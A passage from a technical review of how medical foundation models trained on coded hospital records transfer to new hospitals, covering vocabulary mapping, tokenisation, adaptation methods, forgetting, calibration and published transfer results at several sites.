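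In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024), Guo, Fries and colleagues applied the Stanford model to records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and from MIMIC, the Boston database. They first converted both sets of records to OMOP, a common data model that replaces local codes with standard ones. The Stanford model still processed 51% fewer events at SickKids and 31% fewer in MIMIC than a model with a local vocabulary.

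Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, used the same model on a later version of MIMIC and could map 79.4% of events, so about a fifth were lost. The two studies counted differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues also had British primary-care records with more than 241,000 different codes. They found no mapping from these codes to the Stanford vocabulary, so they could not run the model on these records.

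A hospital should count its lost events by type, because the overall percentage can mislead. If the laboratory has its own code for creatinine and nobody maps it, the woman in the example loses only one event, but it is the only sign of kidney trouble in her record. Losing it would matter little for predicting resistance to ceftriaxone but a great deal for predicting kidney failure.

Mapping can also lose information by merging distinct measurements. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) used a small vocabulary with a single token for potassium, whether measured in whole blood or in serum. The distinction helps doctors tell a falsely high result from a life-threatening one.

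### Which tokens transfer best

Developers have to choose how to build tokens before pretraining, and every hospital that adopts the model inherits the choice. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, compared three such choices in a study published in March 2026:

- Events: one joint token for a test and its result ("CREATININE group 9"), or separate tokens for "CREATININE" and "group 9".
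- Time: the patient's age in days attached to each token, or extra tokens for the gaps between events.
- Workflow: only the final result of a test, or separate events for the order, the collection of the sample and the result.

They pretrained a model for each of the eight combinations on the records of about 2 million SickKids patients. Then they froze the models, fitted logistic-regression heads for 74 tasks, and compared the AUROCs. Joint tokens had higher AUROCs than separate ones in 73 of the 74 tasks, by 0.008 on average, and needed about 40% less computing because the sequences were shorter. Attaching age to the tokens and including the workflow each raised the AUROC by 0.007.

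Joint tokens probably did better because a separate "group 9" token means kidney trouble after creatinine and high blood sugar after glucose, and the model has to learn each pairing from limited data. A further experiment supports this explanation. Both kinds of token worked equally well when the team left out test results, and adding the results improved only the models with joint tokens.

The team then applied the frozen SickKids models to MIMIC and fitted new heads there for 13 tasks. The SickKids vocabulary had no token for 69.8% of MIMIC events. Joint tokens kept their advantage of 0.008, although separate tokens might be expected to cope better because they can combine familiar parts in new ways. The other two choices no longer made a clear difference. The workflow at SickKids reflects local practice, and MIMIC has no such data. The model had learned from children's ages, while MIMIC's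 patients are adults.

The best transferred model had a mean AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model pretrained on MIMIC itself. The loss is small given that the transferred model could use only three in ten events. Hospital records are repetitive, so the events it could use probably carried much of the same information as those it couldn't, and the new heads were also trained on MIMIC's outcomes. The study cannot show how much of the loss came from missing tokens rather than from applying a children's model to adults.

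### PORTER

PORTER, a model from the same Toronto group, avoids the problem of missing tokens by using a description of each event in words. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, published the design in June 2026. It processes a creatinine result in four steps:

1. Software writes a short description, such as "Measurement: creatinine".
2. A text encoder turns the description into a list of numbers, h. The encoder, BioLORD, has been trained to give similar numbers to medical terms with similar meanings, and its weights stay fixed.
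3. A small network processes the result itself, expressed as a position within the laboratory's normal range. If the range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a result of 5.9 becomes (5.9 − 3.5)/1.5 = 1.6, where anything above 1 is high. The network outputs two lists of numbers, γ and β, which change the description to (1 + γ)·h + β.
4. A transformer takes the sequence of these event representations and learns to predict the next event.

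The team compared PORTER with a model that had a fixed vocabulary but the same transformer and training data. All tests used frozen models with logistic-regression heads.

| Test | PORTER | Fixed vocabulary | Model pretrained on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids, standard names, 74 tasks | 0.884 | 0.884 | – |
| SickKids, the hospital's own names, 74 tasks | 0.848 | Cannot run | 0.873 |
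| MIMIC, 36 tasks | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

The second test best isolates the effect of event names, because the patients and outcomes stayed the same and only the names changed. The two sets of names had only two descriptions in common. The team reports that PORTER, without retraining, reached 97.1% of the AUROC of a model trained on the local names. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, a fairer comparison uses only each model's AUROC above 0.5, which gives 93%.

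In MIMIC, the fixed-vocabulary model dropped 69% of events and PORTER dropped none. PORTER did better on 31 of the 36 tasks, but it closed only about a third of the gap to the model pretrained on MIMIC.

Keeping every event was not enough to produce that gain. When the team replaced the encoder's output with random numbers for each description, the AUROC in MIMIC was 0.812, almost the same as with a fixed vocabulary. When they kept the encoder but removed the test results, it was 0.804, worse than for the model that had lost 69% of its events. A low event-loss rate is therefore a poor guide to accuracy if the model can't use both the meaning of the descriptions and the size of the test results.

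The team did not test deeper adaptation, which might also shrink PORTER's advantage. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, full fine-tuning with plentiful local outcomes brought both text models and models with harmonised variables close to the performance of models trained on one dataset.

Another option is to write out the patient's whole history as text and give it to a general language model. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* reports that this approach matched the Stanford model across 15 tasks, and attributes gains on UK Biobank data partly to better coverage of the codes. Gupta and colleagues adapted the language model Mistral-7B this way. The AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772 when they replaced the descriptions with code tokens new to the model.

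Gupta and colleagues' model took 0.3 seconds per patient, though, about 75 times as long as the Stanford model. PORTER encodes each description only once and reuses the patient representation for every task. Across the 74 SickKids tasks, a whole-history method needed 329 times as much computing as PORTER and was less accurate.

### How much of the model to change

Once its records are in the right form, a hospital can adapt the model to one of four depths. Computing is measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

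| Depth | What changes | Local data | Computing in published examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with a task head | Only the head, about 770 numbers | Outcomes for each task | 0.14 GPU-hours | The representation lacks what the task needs |
| Continued pretraining, then a head | All the weights, then the head | Unlabelled records of many patients, plus outcomes | Up to four GPUs working together | Forgetting |
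| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to the original weights | Unlabelled records, outcomes or both | 111 GPU-hours for a large language model | Forgetting, and overfitting with few outcomes |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights and the head, for each task | Many outcomes for each task | 1.5 GPU-hours | Overfitting and forgetting |

The figures of 0.14 and 1.5 GPU-hours come from Gupta and colleagues' test on MIMIC, which adapted the Stanford model to predict death in intensive care. The model's AUROC was 0.793 when frozen and 0.861 after full fine-tuning. XGBoost, trained from scratch on simple counts of each code, reached 0.817. The training data included 5,881 deaths, so the hospital had enough outcomes to train its own model instead of using the frozen one. Full fine-tuning beat both the frozen model and XGBoost on all four tasks.

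A frozen model can't learn to separate patients whose representations are alike. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review of imaging models, likewise reports that training only the head takes little compute and prevents the model from forgetting what it already learned, but cannot adjust the internal representation to a very different setting.

Continued pretraining can make that adjustment without labelled outcomes. Guo, Fries and colleagues resumed next-event training on local records and stopped when the error on separate patients no longer improved. With 10% of the SickKids patients or 40% of the MIMIC patients, the adapted model matched, within the margin of error, a foundation model trained from scratch on all the local data. Each sample still contained more than 100,000 patients. Continued pretraining did not change the vocabulary, so events missing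 from it were still dropped.

Low-rank adapters leave the original weights in place and add a small correction. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + s·B·A,

where s is a fixed scale and only B and A change during training. For a matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, W₀ has about 590,000 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they have about 12,000 between them, or 2%. As *iLoRA* (2026) explains, B usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and the hospital can later add the correction to W₀ so that predictions take no extra time.

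Gupta and colleagues used adapters twice, first to continue pretraining on unlabelled records and then to fit each task. Leaving out either stage lowered the AUROC on all four tasks. *EHRAdapt* (2026) also keeps the language model frozen, but trains a new input layer for 78,388 kinds of medical event. This changes between 0.1% and 0.6% of the weights.

### When fine-tuning makes a model worse

Burkhart and colleagues pretrained a model on MIMIC, fine-tuned it on the same data for four tasks, and tested it at the University of Chicago Medical Center. They then fine-tuned it further on 5% of the Chicago patients, who had 6,997 hospital stays. The last column is estimated from the outcome rates in that sample.

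| Outcome | AUROC in Chicago before local fine-tuning | After | Cases in the local training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.615 | 0.766 | About 310 |
| Mechanical ventilation after the first day | 0.675 | 0.808 | About 140 |
| Death in hospital | 0.914 | 0.892 | About 150 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.750 | 0.727 | About 1,830 |

A shortage of cases can't fully explain why predictions of death and long stays got worse. Ventilation had about as many cases as death, yet its predictions improved greatly, and long stays had by far the most cases. The timing may have mattered more. The training patients first came to the hospital in March and early April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the test patients came later. A model fitted closely to those weeks might have learned patterns that soon changed. Even unusual local data improved predictions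 of intensive care and ventilation, which depend heavily on local policy, because the MIMIC model predicted them so poorly. It already predicted death well, so fitting it to unusual data could more easily make it worse.

For each task, a hospital should therefore test each adapted version and the version before it on later patients, and keep whichever performs better.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on new data. *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion* (2021) describes it in medical imaging, where fine-tuning a model at a second institution makes it perform worse at the first. *Continual learning of longitudinal health records* (2021) describes the same risk when a hospital keeps retraining a model on new records.

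Adapters do not prevent a model from getting worse on data it was trained on earlier. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune a medical image-and-text model on one dataset, and then on a dataset from another field of medicine. The model's performance on the first dataset fell by more than 50%. But adapters make the loss reversible, because the original weights still exist. A hospital that keeps a separate adapter for each task can switch between them.

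The usual remedy is to mix some of the original training data into the new data. According to *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025), 1–5% can be enough. A hospital that has only downloaded the weights can't do this because it has none of Stanford's records. It could instead blend the adapted weights with the original ones. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested this on German clinical language models of several sizes, and every blended model did at least as well as its original on average. The tests covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so it is unclear whether blending would preserve what a model has learned about patient histories.

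Worse predictions at Stanford may not matter to a hospital that uses the model only on its own patients. The hospital could still be harmed if the model forgets conditions that rarely appear in its records, and an average AUROC over common tasks would not reveal this. Guo, Fries and colleagues describe forgetting as an underexplored problem for models of this kind.

### Fitting, calibrating and testing the local version

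A task head can learn from few examples, but half of them usually need to be patients who had the outcome. Guo, Fries and colleagues found that after continued pretraining, 128 examples per task were enough to match the average AUROC of a decision-tree model trained on all the local data. At SickKids, 92 of 37,960 patients developed a dangerously low sodium level, so collecting 64 such cases, half of the 128, would take about 26,000 patients. The team also tuned the heads on the full validation set, so it used more than 128 labelled patients.

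A head fitted to equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome will greatly overestimate the risk. The team corrected each prediction p with the true outcome rate b:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b)/b).

With a training rate of 50% and an outcome rate of 2%, the outcome-rate formula for pooled models changes a raw prediction of 80% to 7.5%. The formula's assumption is safer here because the training examples and the future patients come from the same hospital.

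The hospital has to set aside patients for the final test before continued pretraining, not just before fitting the head. Otherwise the model may already have trained on what later happened to those patients. Splitting by date is closest to actual use. In the tokenisation study, pretraining could include a test patient's records from before the cut-off date, but none from after it.

### A separate version for each hospital

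If ten hospitals each need five predictions, a pooled approach requires maintaining five models. A frozen foundation model requires 50 task heads, and full fine-tuning produces 50 versions of the whole model. A good result for one hospital's version is only indirect evidence about another's, so each hospital needs to test its own version with enough outcomes to make the test informative.

Updates to the shared model affect every version adapted from it. A new release will generally produce different representations for the same patients, so the old heads no longer fit. Continued pretraining has the same effect within a hospital. If the models are frozen, fixing this takes fairly little computation. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), researchers replaced a language model of 8 billion weights with one of 27 billion, and only had to recompute the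 representations and refit the heads on ordinary processors. A hospital would then have to repeat calibration and the final test.

Local changes can break a hospital's adapted version even if the shared model stays the same. Hospitals often develop models on a research database with standard codes, then run them on live data with local names. If the model has a fixed vocabulary, a renamed laboratory test disappears from the input, and the model continues to produce predictions. PORTER's test with the hospital's own names imitates this situation. A hospital with a fixed-vocabulary model should monitor the share of dropped events for each type of data, because a sudden rise would be visible long before enough outcomes had accumulated to show a fall in accuracy.

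### Local weights and the site indicator

In a hospital's own task head, a(s) + w(s)·g(x), the intercept a(s) acts like the offset in a pooled model. The weights w(s) act like interactions between the hospital and the predictors, so they can also change how patients rank. A site indicator would add nothing to this head, because it has the same value for every patient and the intercept already accounts for it.

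The indicator becomes useful again when several hospitals fit a head together. They can compute representations with the same foundation model, pool them with the outcomes, and fit

log-odds = a_s + w·g(x),

with one set of weights w and an offset for each hospital. A new hospital with few outcomes could keep w and estimate only its own offset, which amounts to recalibrating the intercept. As outcomes accumulate, it could let its weights move away from the shared ones. This only works if the hospitals leave g unchanged or adapt it together, because separate continued pretraining would give each of them a different g.

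Hospitals can also pretrain a model together and keep separate prediction heads. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, pretraining on all three health systems gave a mean AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.810 when each system pretrained its own model. The gain was small because even the smallest system had 22,000 patients. Shared pretraining helped most where data were scarce, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples in this study.

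## How well adapted foundation models predict at new hospitals

In 2024, Guo and colleagues published the first multi-hospital test of continued pretraining for a foundation model of coded hospital records. They used the Stanford model to predict eight outcomes at SickKids in Toronto and in MIMIC, the Boston database. Other teams have since moved similar models to hospitals in Chicago, Switzerland, Germany and Italy. The results vary widely, and much of the variation depends on how many labelled patients the new hospital had.

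### The Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

The eight outcomes were death in hospital, a long stay, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal laboratory results. At each site, the team fitted logistic-regression heads to the Stanford model's patient representations, once with the model frozen and once after continuing its pretraining on local records. For comparison, they trained a decision-tree model from scratch on all the site's labelled patients. The table shows averages over the eight outcomes.

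| | SickKids AUROC | SickKids ECE | MIMIC AUROC | MIMIC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local decision trees | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.807 | 0.016 |
| Stanford model, frozen | 0.880 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| Stanford model after continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.006 | 0.848 | 0.005 |

The frozen model's lead in AUROC was within the margin of error at both sites. At SickKids, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.009 to 0.072. After continued pretraining, the lead was about 0.04 and statistically significant at both sites.

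The foundation models were also better calibrated. The trees' predicted risks were off by about 1.5 percentage points on average, a large error when the average outcome affects only about 4% of SickKids patients. However, the foundation models' task heads were trained on local outcomes, so their good calibration did not carry over from Stanford. A hospital could probably remove much of the difference by recalibrating its trees.

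The results for individual outcomes follow a strong pattern that isn't visible in the averages. The next table shows the Stanford model's AUROC minus the trees' AUROC for each outcome, starting with the most common at SickKids.

| Outcome | SickKids cases | Frozen | Adapted | MIMIC cases | Frozen | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 6,115 | −0.051 | −0.027 | 12,215 | −0.039 | −0.008 |
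| Readmission | 2,275 | −0.009 | +0.021 | 259 | +0.076 | +0.054 |
| Anaemia | 1,073 | −0.001 | +0.027 | 2,954 | −0.024 | −0.003 |
| Low platelets | 726 | +0.009 | +0.014 | 1,342 | +0.013 | +0.037 |
| Low blood sugar | 459 | +0.035 | +0.038 | 719 | +0.022 | +0.047 |
| High potassium | 352 | +0.044 | +0.073 | 375 | +0.100 | +0.118 |
| Death in hospital | 216 | +0.048 | +0.064 | 1,599 | +0.006 | +0.022 |
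| Low sodium | 92 | +0.142 | +0.174 | 385 | +0.019 | +0.047 |

At SickKids, the frozen model's advantage grows consistently as outcomes get rarer. The pattern is nearly as consistent in MIMIC, where readmission is the rarest outcome and anaemia the second most common. This is probably because the trees have to learn everything from the local cases, while the frozen model uses them only to fit its head.

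The trees predicted long stays best at both sites, even after the foundation model had continued pretraining. Long stays were by far the most common outcome, but they also depend on local discharge habits, so the number of cases may not fully explain the trees' lead. Anaemia is a cleaner example because it has little to do with hospital policy. MIMIC had nearly 3,000 cases of it, and the trees were slightly ahead there too.

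Leaving out low sodium would more than halve the frozen model's average lead at SickKids. There are so few cases of low sodium that the trees' AUROC for it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.96.

Performance also depended on where the foundation model was pretrained. Guo and colleagues pretrained one model at SickKids and another on MIMIC, then tested each on the other's data. The frozen SickKids model had a mean AUROC of 0.78 on MIMIC, lower than the locally trained trees, and the frozen MIMIC model only matched the trees at SickKids. The Stanford model did significantly better than either. Continued pretraining raised the AUROC of the SickKids and MIMIC models by about 0.04, which put both ahead of the trees on average.

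### A weaker result at Columbia

A later test at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, which has records of 5 million patients, was less favourable. A Stanford model with a local task head did worse than both a model pretrained on Columbia's own records and a baseline trained separately for each task.

One possible explanation is the difference in recording density. Records at one of the two institutions contain 118.4 events per patient per year, compared with 28.6 at the other, so the histories given to the Stanford model differed in length and detail from those it was trained on. But a local head can compensate for much thinner histories. At SickKids, the Stanford model lost half of all events because its vocabulary lacked their codes, and it still matched the trees. The fourfold difference in density is larger than that loss and could reduce performance more, but it is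 unlikely to be the only cause.

The same evidence makes it less likely that the model failed because it could not recognise Columbia's codes. PORTER reads descriptions of events and drops none, but it closed only about a third of the gap to a model pretrained on the target hospital's data. Missing codes could still matter for a particular task if they include the best predictors of its outcome.

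A newer architecture could favour the local model if Columbia's researchers used one, but Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking can be explained without it. They used the same architecture for all their foundation models, and those pretrained locally had a mean AUROC about 0.02 higher than the frozen Stanford model at both sites. Continued pretraining of the Stanford model almost closed the gap. A locally pretrained model should therefore be expected to outperform an external model that is given only a new head, as at Columbia.

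The number of labels also best explains why the task-specific baseline won. A hospital system with 5 million patients will have thousands of cases of most common outcomes, and with that many cases the frozen model lost to tree-based models in Toronto and Boston too. The same explanation fits Gupta and colleagues' test, where XGBoost beat the frozen Stanford model. The results from Columbia and SickKids are therefore compatible. Researchers at Columbia could test this explanation directly by training both models on progressively smaller samples and checking whether the ranking reverses.

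### Predictions without local labels

A hospital without recorded outcomes has to get both the foundation model and the task head from elsewhere. Burkhart and colleagues tested this before the local fine-tuning described earlier. They used MIMIC outcomes to train predictors in two ways, by adding heads to their frozen MIMIC model and by fine-tuning all its weights, and then applied both to 53,991 hospital stays in Chicago. The table gives the AUROCs.

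| Outcome | Frozen, Boston | Frozen, Chicago | Fine-tuned, Boston | Fine-tuned, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.795 | 0.615 |
| Mechanical ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 0.675 |

Predictions of death transferred well to Chicago, but the frozen model's predictions of intensive care were little better than chance. Fine-tuning on Boston's outcomes hardly changed the results in Boston but raised the AUROC in Chicago for all four outcomes, by as much as 0.10 for long stays. This may be because fine-tuning made the representation depend more on the patient's condition and less on how Boston keeps its records.

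Different outcome rates can't explain the failures. Among patients who were not in intensive care on the first day, just under 5% went there later at each hospital, and the rates of later ventilation were also nearly equal. The model could not predict which patients the Chicago hospital would move to intensive care. The outcome-rate adjustment for pooled models would have changed almost nothing.

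Recording density may have contributed much more in Chicago than in a test with a local head. In the first 24 hours, the average stay produced 97 tokens in Boston and 405 in Chicago. In Boston, a dense record was also a sign of intensive care. The team used an algorithm to pick out patients with unusual representations, and 87% of those it picked out in Boston had been in intensive care within a day. They averaged 467 tokens. In Chicago, even the patients it did not pick out averaged 352. A model that had learned to associate dense records with intensive care would make errors at a hospital that records everyone in detail.

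The same algorithm classed 48% of Chicago stays as unusual, compared with 9% in Boston. Yet the fine-tuned model ranked the unusual Chicago patients slightly more accurately than the ordinary ones for every outcome. A hospital that has only unlabelled records can use such a check to learn that its records differ from the training data, but not to decide which patients' predictions to trust.

The Chicago test was unusually hard because its patients were treated during the COVID-19 pandemic and Boston's were treated before it. Burkhart and colleagues also acknowledge that the two hospitals' data may not have been perfectly standardised. Either problem could have lowered the AUROC for intensive care and ventilation.

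Intensive-care models have also predicted poorly without labels from the new hospital. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) pretrained a model on 57,726 MIMIC stays and fine-tuned it there for 18 tasks. Without further training, its average AUROC on other datasets was only about 0.65. Each of those datasets contained only 34 to 47 of the 951 variables the model had learned from. Missing variables are probably only part of the reason, because the model kept much of its accuracy without retraining when the team cut the MIMIC data to 72 core variables. The number of events recorded per stay also differed greatly between the other datasets, averaging 3,471 in HiRID, a Swiss hospital database, and 215 in eICU.

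*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025; full preprint April 2026) introduced ICareFM, which was designed to work without labels for each new task. The first version learned from 650,000 stays in the US, Europe and China. During pretraining it predicts the time until future events, and the team uses this ability to predict outcomes that had no labels in training. They report that the model outperformed conventional models and other recent foundation models, and that it transferred to unseen hospitals. Training on a large, varied set of hospitals should make the model less dependent on one hospital's recording habits, which was the Boston models' weakness in Chicago.

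### With tens or hundreds of local labels

A small number of labelled outcomes can quickly improve predictions. With 1% of the labelled data from HiRID, or about 300 stays, Jang and colleagues' model reached an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which part of each long record it received.

Guo and colleagues' experiment is the most informative for very small samples because it compared foundation models with trees at sizes from 2 to 1,024 labelled patients. The frozen model's AUROC was on average 13% higher than the trees', and continued pretraining raised this to 19%. The difference was significant at almost every size in both datasets. The foundation models were usually better calibrated too, but several of those differences were within the margin of error.

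*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that EHR-FM, a model pretrained on more than 5 million patients from Taiwan and several US states, outperformed a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients when both were tested at Stanford. The tests covered six diagnoses, including heart attack, lupus and pancreatic cancer, using between 1 and 128 patients with each diagnosis and the same number without it. EHR-FM had the higher AUROC at nearly every sample size.

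The version of EHR-FM closest in size to the Stanford model also outperformed it, so a larger network doesn't explain the advantage. To prepare the data, the team mainly converted all records to the same codes. For Taiwan's local codes, they used official conversion tables where they existed and had a language model propose matches for others. For Stanford's codes, they used official tables first and then matched descriptions by meaning. More than 20% of the codes had not matched before this step.

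This result seems to conflict with the one at Columbia, where local pretraining worked better. But EHR-FM was pretrained on about twice as many patients as the Stanford model, from more than one health system, and its pretraining data were rich in diagnoses, which it was tested on predicting. The Stanford test also covered only 6,739 patients, and some of the diagnoses are rare. The result is good evidence that outside records can be useful, but weaker evidence that they are better than local ones.

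In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) measured how the advantage changed as the sample grew. They pretrained a network to forecast patients' measurements in two of three intensive-care datasets, then fine-tuned it on the third to predict death. Two of the datasets, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same Boston hospital, so only the test on eICU used hospitals absent from pretraining.

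The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for eICU, as a percentage. AUPRC measures how well the model finds the patients who die without raising too many false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate, so the figures look much lower than AUROCs.

| Labelled eICU stays | Pretrained, all weights fine-tuned | Pretrained, only the head fitted | Same network from scratch |
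|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 20.9 |
| 5,000 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| 9,000 | 35.2 | 29.5 | 31.6 |

With 1,000 stays, even the frozen model clearly outperformed the network trained from scratch. With 5,000 stays, the frozen model fell behind because more labels helped it only a little. The fully fine-tuned model stayed ahead, but its lead halved. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* found a similar turning point.

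For MIMIC-III, pretraining gave a clear advantage only above 500 stays. If one patient in ten dies, 500 stays contain 50 deaths, close to the 64 cases in Guo and colleagues' samples of 128, so the two studies are easier to compare by number of cases than by number of patients. However, the comparison was with a network trained from scratch, which is a weak baseline at these sizes. The MIMIC-III study did not include decision trees, which can often learn more from a small table of measurements.

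### With thousands of local labels

A hospital with plenty of labels gains less from a foundation model, and may have to retrain all of the model's weights to gain anything. On HiRID and PhysioNet 2012, Jang and colleagues' pretrained model did better with 30% of the local data (about 9,500 and 3,500 stays, respectively) than the same network trained from scratch on all of it. The HiRID result is better evidence of transfer between hospitals, because PhysioNet 2012 covers earlier patients at the same Boston hospital as MIMIC.

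The exception was eICU, where Jang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the size of the dataset (127,549 stays). With full fine-tuning, the model's AUROC for death in intensive care was 0.864 in eICU, only slightly above the 0.857 that an earlier benchmark reported for decision trees. In HiRID, the corresponding figures were 0.927 and 0.844. That is a surprisingly large lead over a well-tuned method, and some of it may come from differences in set-up, because the team took the comparison figures from other studies. On MIMIC itself, XGBoost had a published AUROC of 0.886 for death in hospital, slightly above the foundation model's 0.880.

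Pretraining on another country's records can still help when labels are plentiful. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of EHR-FM for 11 diseases in US patients. The mean AUROC was 0.884 without pretraining, 0.898 with pretraining on 6 billion tokens from Taiwan, 0.910 with pretraining on 100 million US tokens repeated 60 times, and 0.912 with pretraining on a mixture of both. The Taiwanese data provided about half the benefit of the US data, despite having 60 times as many distinct tokens, and added little when combined with the US data.

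In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* (October 2026), Nicora, Negri and colleagues applied the frozen Stanford model to a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They predicted how long patients would stay from what staff had recorded by midnight on the day of admission and any earlier history at the hospital. After exclusions, they had 81,371 admissions and used 80% of the patients for training. They took the logarithm of stay length so that a few very long stays would not dominate, then measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that a model explains.

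The best model using Stanford representations had an R² of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for the best model using code counts. Its median error was 3.0 days, compared with 3.1 to 3.2 days for the models using code counts. A model with only age, sex, department and recent admissions explained half the variation. Much of the 0.705 therefore comes from knowing what kind of care the patient needs, since rehabilitation patients stay far longer than surgical patients.

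Within departments, the ranking depended on the kind of care:

| | Best model with Stanford representations, R² | Best model with code counts, R² | Median length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All departments | 0.705 | 0.685 | 11 days |
| Rehabilitation | 0.33 | 0.36 | 22 days |
| Oncology | 0.16 | 0.17 | 7 days |

In surgery, the Stanford representations predicted better than code counts, with an R² of 0.569. In rehabilitation and oncology, code counts were slightly better. Recovery in rehabilitation depends on how well a patient could function beforehand and on local care pathways, both of which may be hard to learn from Stanford's records. In oncology, ten codes made up 99% of one type of recorded observation, and the data lacked cancer stage, so both methods had little information to predict from.

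The team mapped 98% of diagnosis codes, 75% of procedures and 69% of laboratory measurements to the Stanford vocabulary, but only 36% of drugs. They replaced codes missing from the model's vocabulary with equivalent or more general ones up to three steps away in the code hierarchy. This keeps an event in the record but can lose detail, for example when a drug class replaces a specific drug.

In Pavia, the Stanford representations predicted better than code counts for patients with a single admission (R² of 0.797 versus 0.726) but worse for those with several (0.618 versus 0.679). The code counts also included earlier admissions, so both methods had access to the history. Compressing a long history into one list of 768 numbers may lose details that matter for the current stay, though the study did not test this.

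It is also unclear why the Stanford model had a small advantage here when trees were better at predicting long stays in Toronto and Boston. The best Italian model used a neural network as its task head, whereas Guo and colleagues used logistic regression, which is less able to combine the numbers in a representation. The Italian comparison may also have put the code-count models at a disadvantage, because they could use codes from earlier admissions only if these mapped to the Stanford vocabulary, a restriction that a model built only for Pavia would not need. When the team trained on patients from before the pandemic and tested on those from after its start, the Stanford representations still did better, with an R² of 0.65 compared with 0.608.

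The most favourable result with plentiful data comes from the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart. A talk announcement by CAIM (2026), a centre for medical AI in Vienna, reports that ICareFM, adapted in stages, outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. By then the project had 16 intensive-care and emergency datasets covering over 1.1 million stays.

The Stuttgart team measures the benefit as "local patient equivalence", the number of labelled local patients that a hospital-specific model would need to match ICareFM. They train local models on increasing numbers of patients until their accuracy reaches that of the shared model. For example, if a local model has an AUROC of 0.80 with 2,000 patients and 0.84 with 10,000, a shared model with an AUROC of 0.84 has a local patient equivalence of 10,000. This is easier for a hospital to interpret than a difference in AUROC, but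 it depends on how good the local model is. A poorly tuned local model improves slowly as patients are added, which makes the shared model seem more valuable. The result also depends on how many local patients were used to adapt ICareFM. Outperforming a local model trained on 60,000 patients is much more impressive if ICareFM was adapted with 500 patients than with 60,000.

All these comparisons used past records, so a higher AUROC in Stuttgart or Toronto doesn't yet show that patients there would do better. In intensive care, clinicians have used only a handful of the hundreds of published machine-learning models at the bedside, and researchers have tested even fewer in rigorous trials, according to *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026).

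### Clinical notes and general language models

Some foundation models work from doctors' notes instead of coded events. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied one called ClinicLLM, trained on 7.2 million notes from four hospitals in one New York health system. The model used doctors' admission notes to predict whether patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It did worse at the hospitals with fewer notes, and among older patients and those with many other illnesses.

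The team tried three remedies: fine-tuning a separate version for each hospital, adding similar notes from other hospitals to the smaller hospitals' training data, and training versions for groups of similar patients. Separate versions for each hospital worked best, raising the AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where data were scarce. All four hospitals had supplied notes for pretraining, so the study did not test how well the shared model adapts to a new hospital.

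General-purpose language models can also make predictions from coded records once the codes have been written out as text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two language models in this way and compared them with decision trees and EHR-FM on the same 11 diseases. The mean AUROCs were:

| | US patients | Taiwanese patients |
|---|---|---|
| BioMedLM, a biomedical language model | 0.742 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a general language model | 0.864 | 0.896 |
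| LightGBM decision trees | 0.858 | 0.934 |
| EHR-FM, smallest version | 0.901 | 0.951 |

The general model did much better than the biomedical one, but it matched the tree-based models in the US and did worse than them in Taiwan. The comparison favours EHR-FM, which was pretrained on data from other patients in the same two sources. Qwen2.5-3B is also a small model from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how current language models would perform.

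Sun and colleagues also trained versions of their model on text. For breast cancer in US patients, the best text version had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.918 for the version that used codes. Much of the text model's training went into memorising the names of codes, since the first few letters of a long diagnosis make the rest easy to predict. Text was more useful in the study of seven intensive-care datasets, where hospitals used different codes for the same things. Sun and colleagues had already converted their records to common codes, so text had less to add.

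## Medical images: traces of the hospital in shared models

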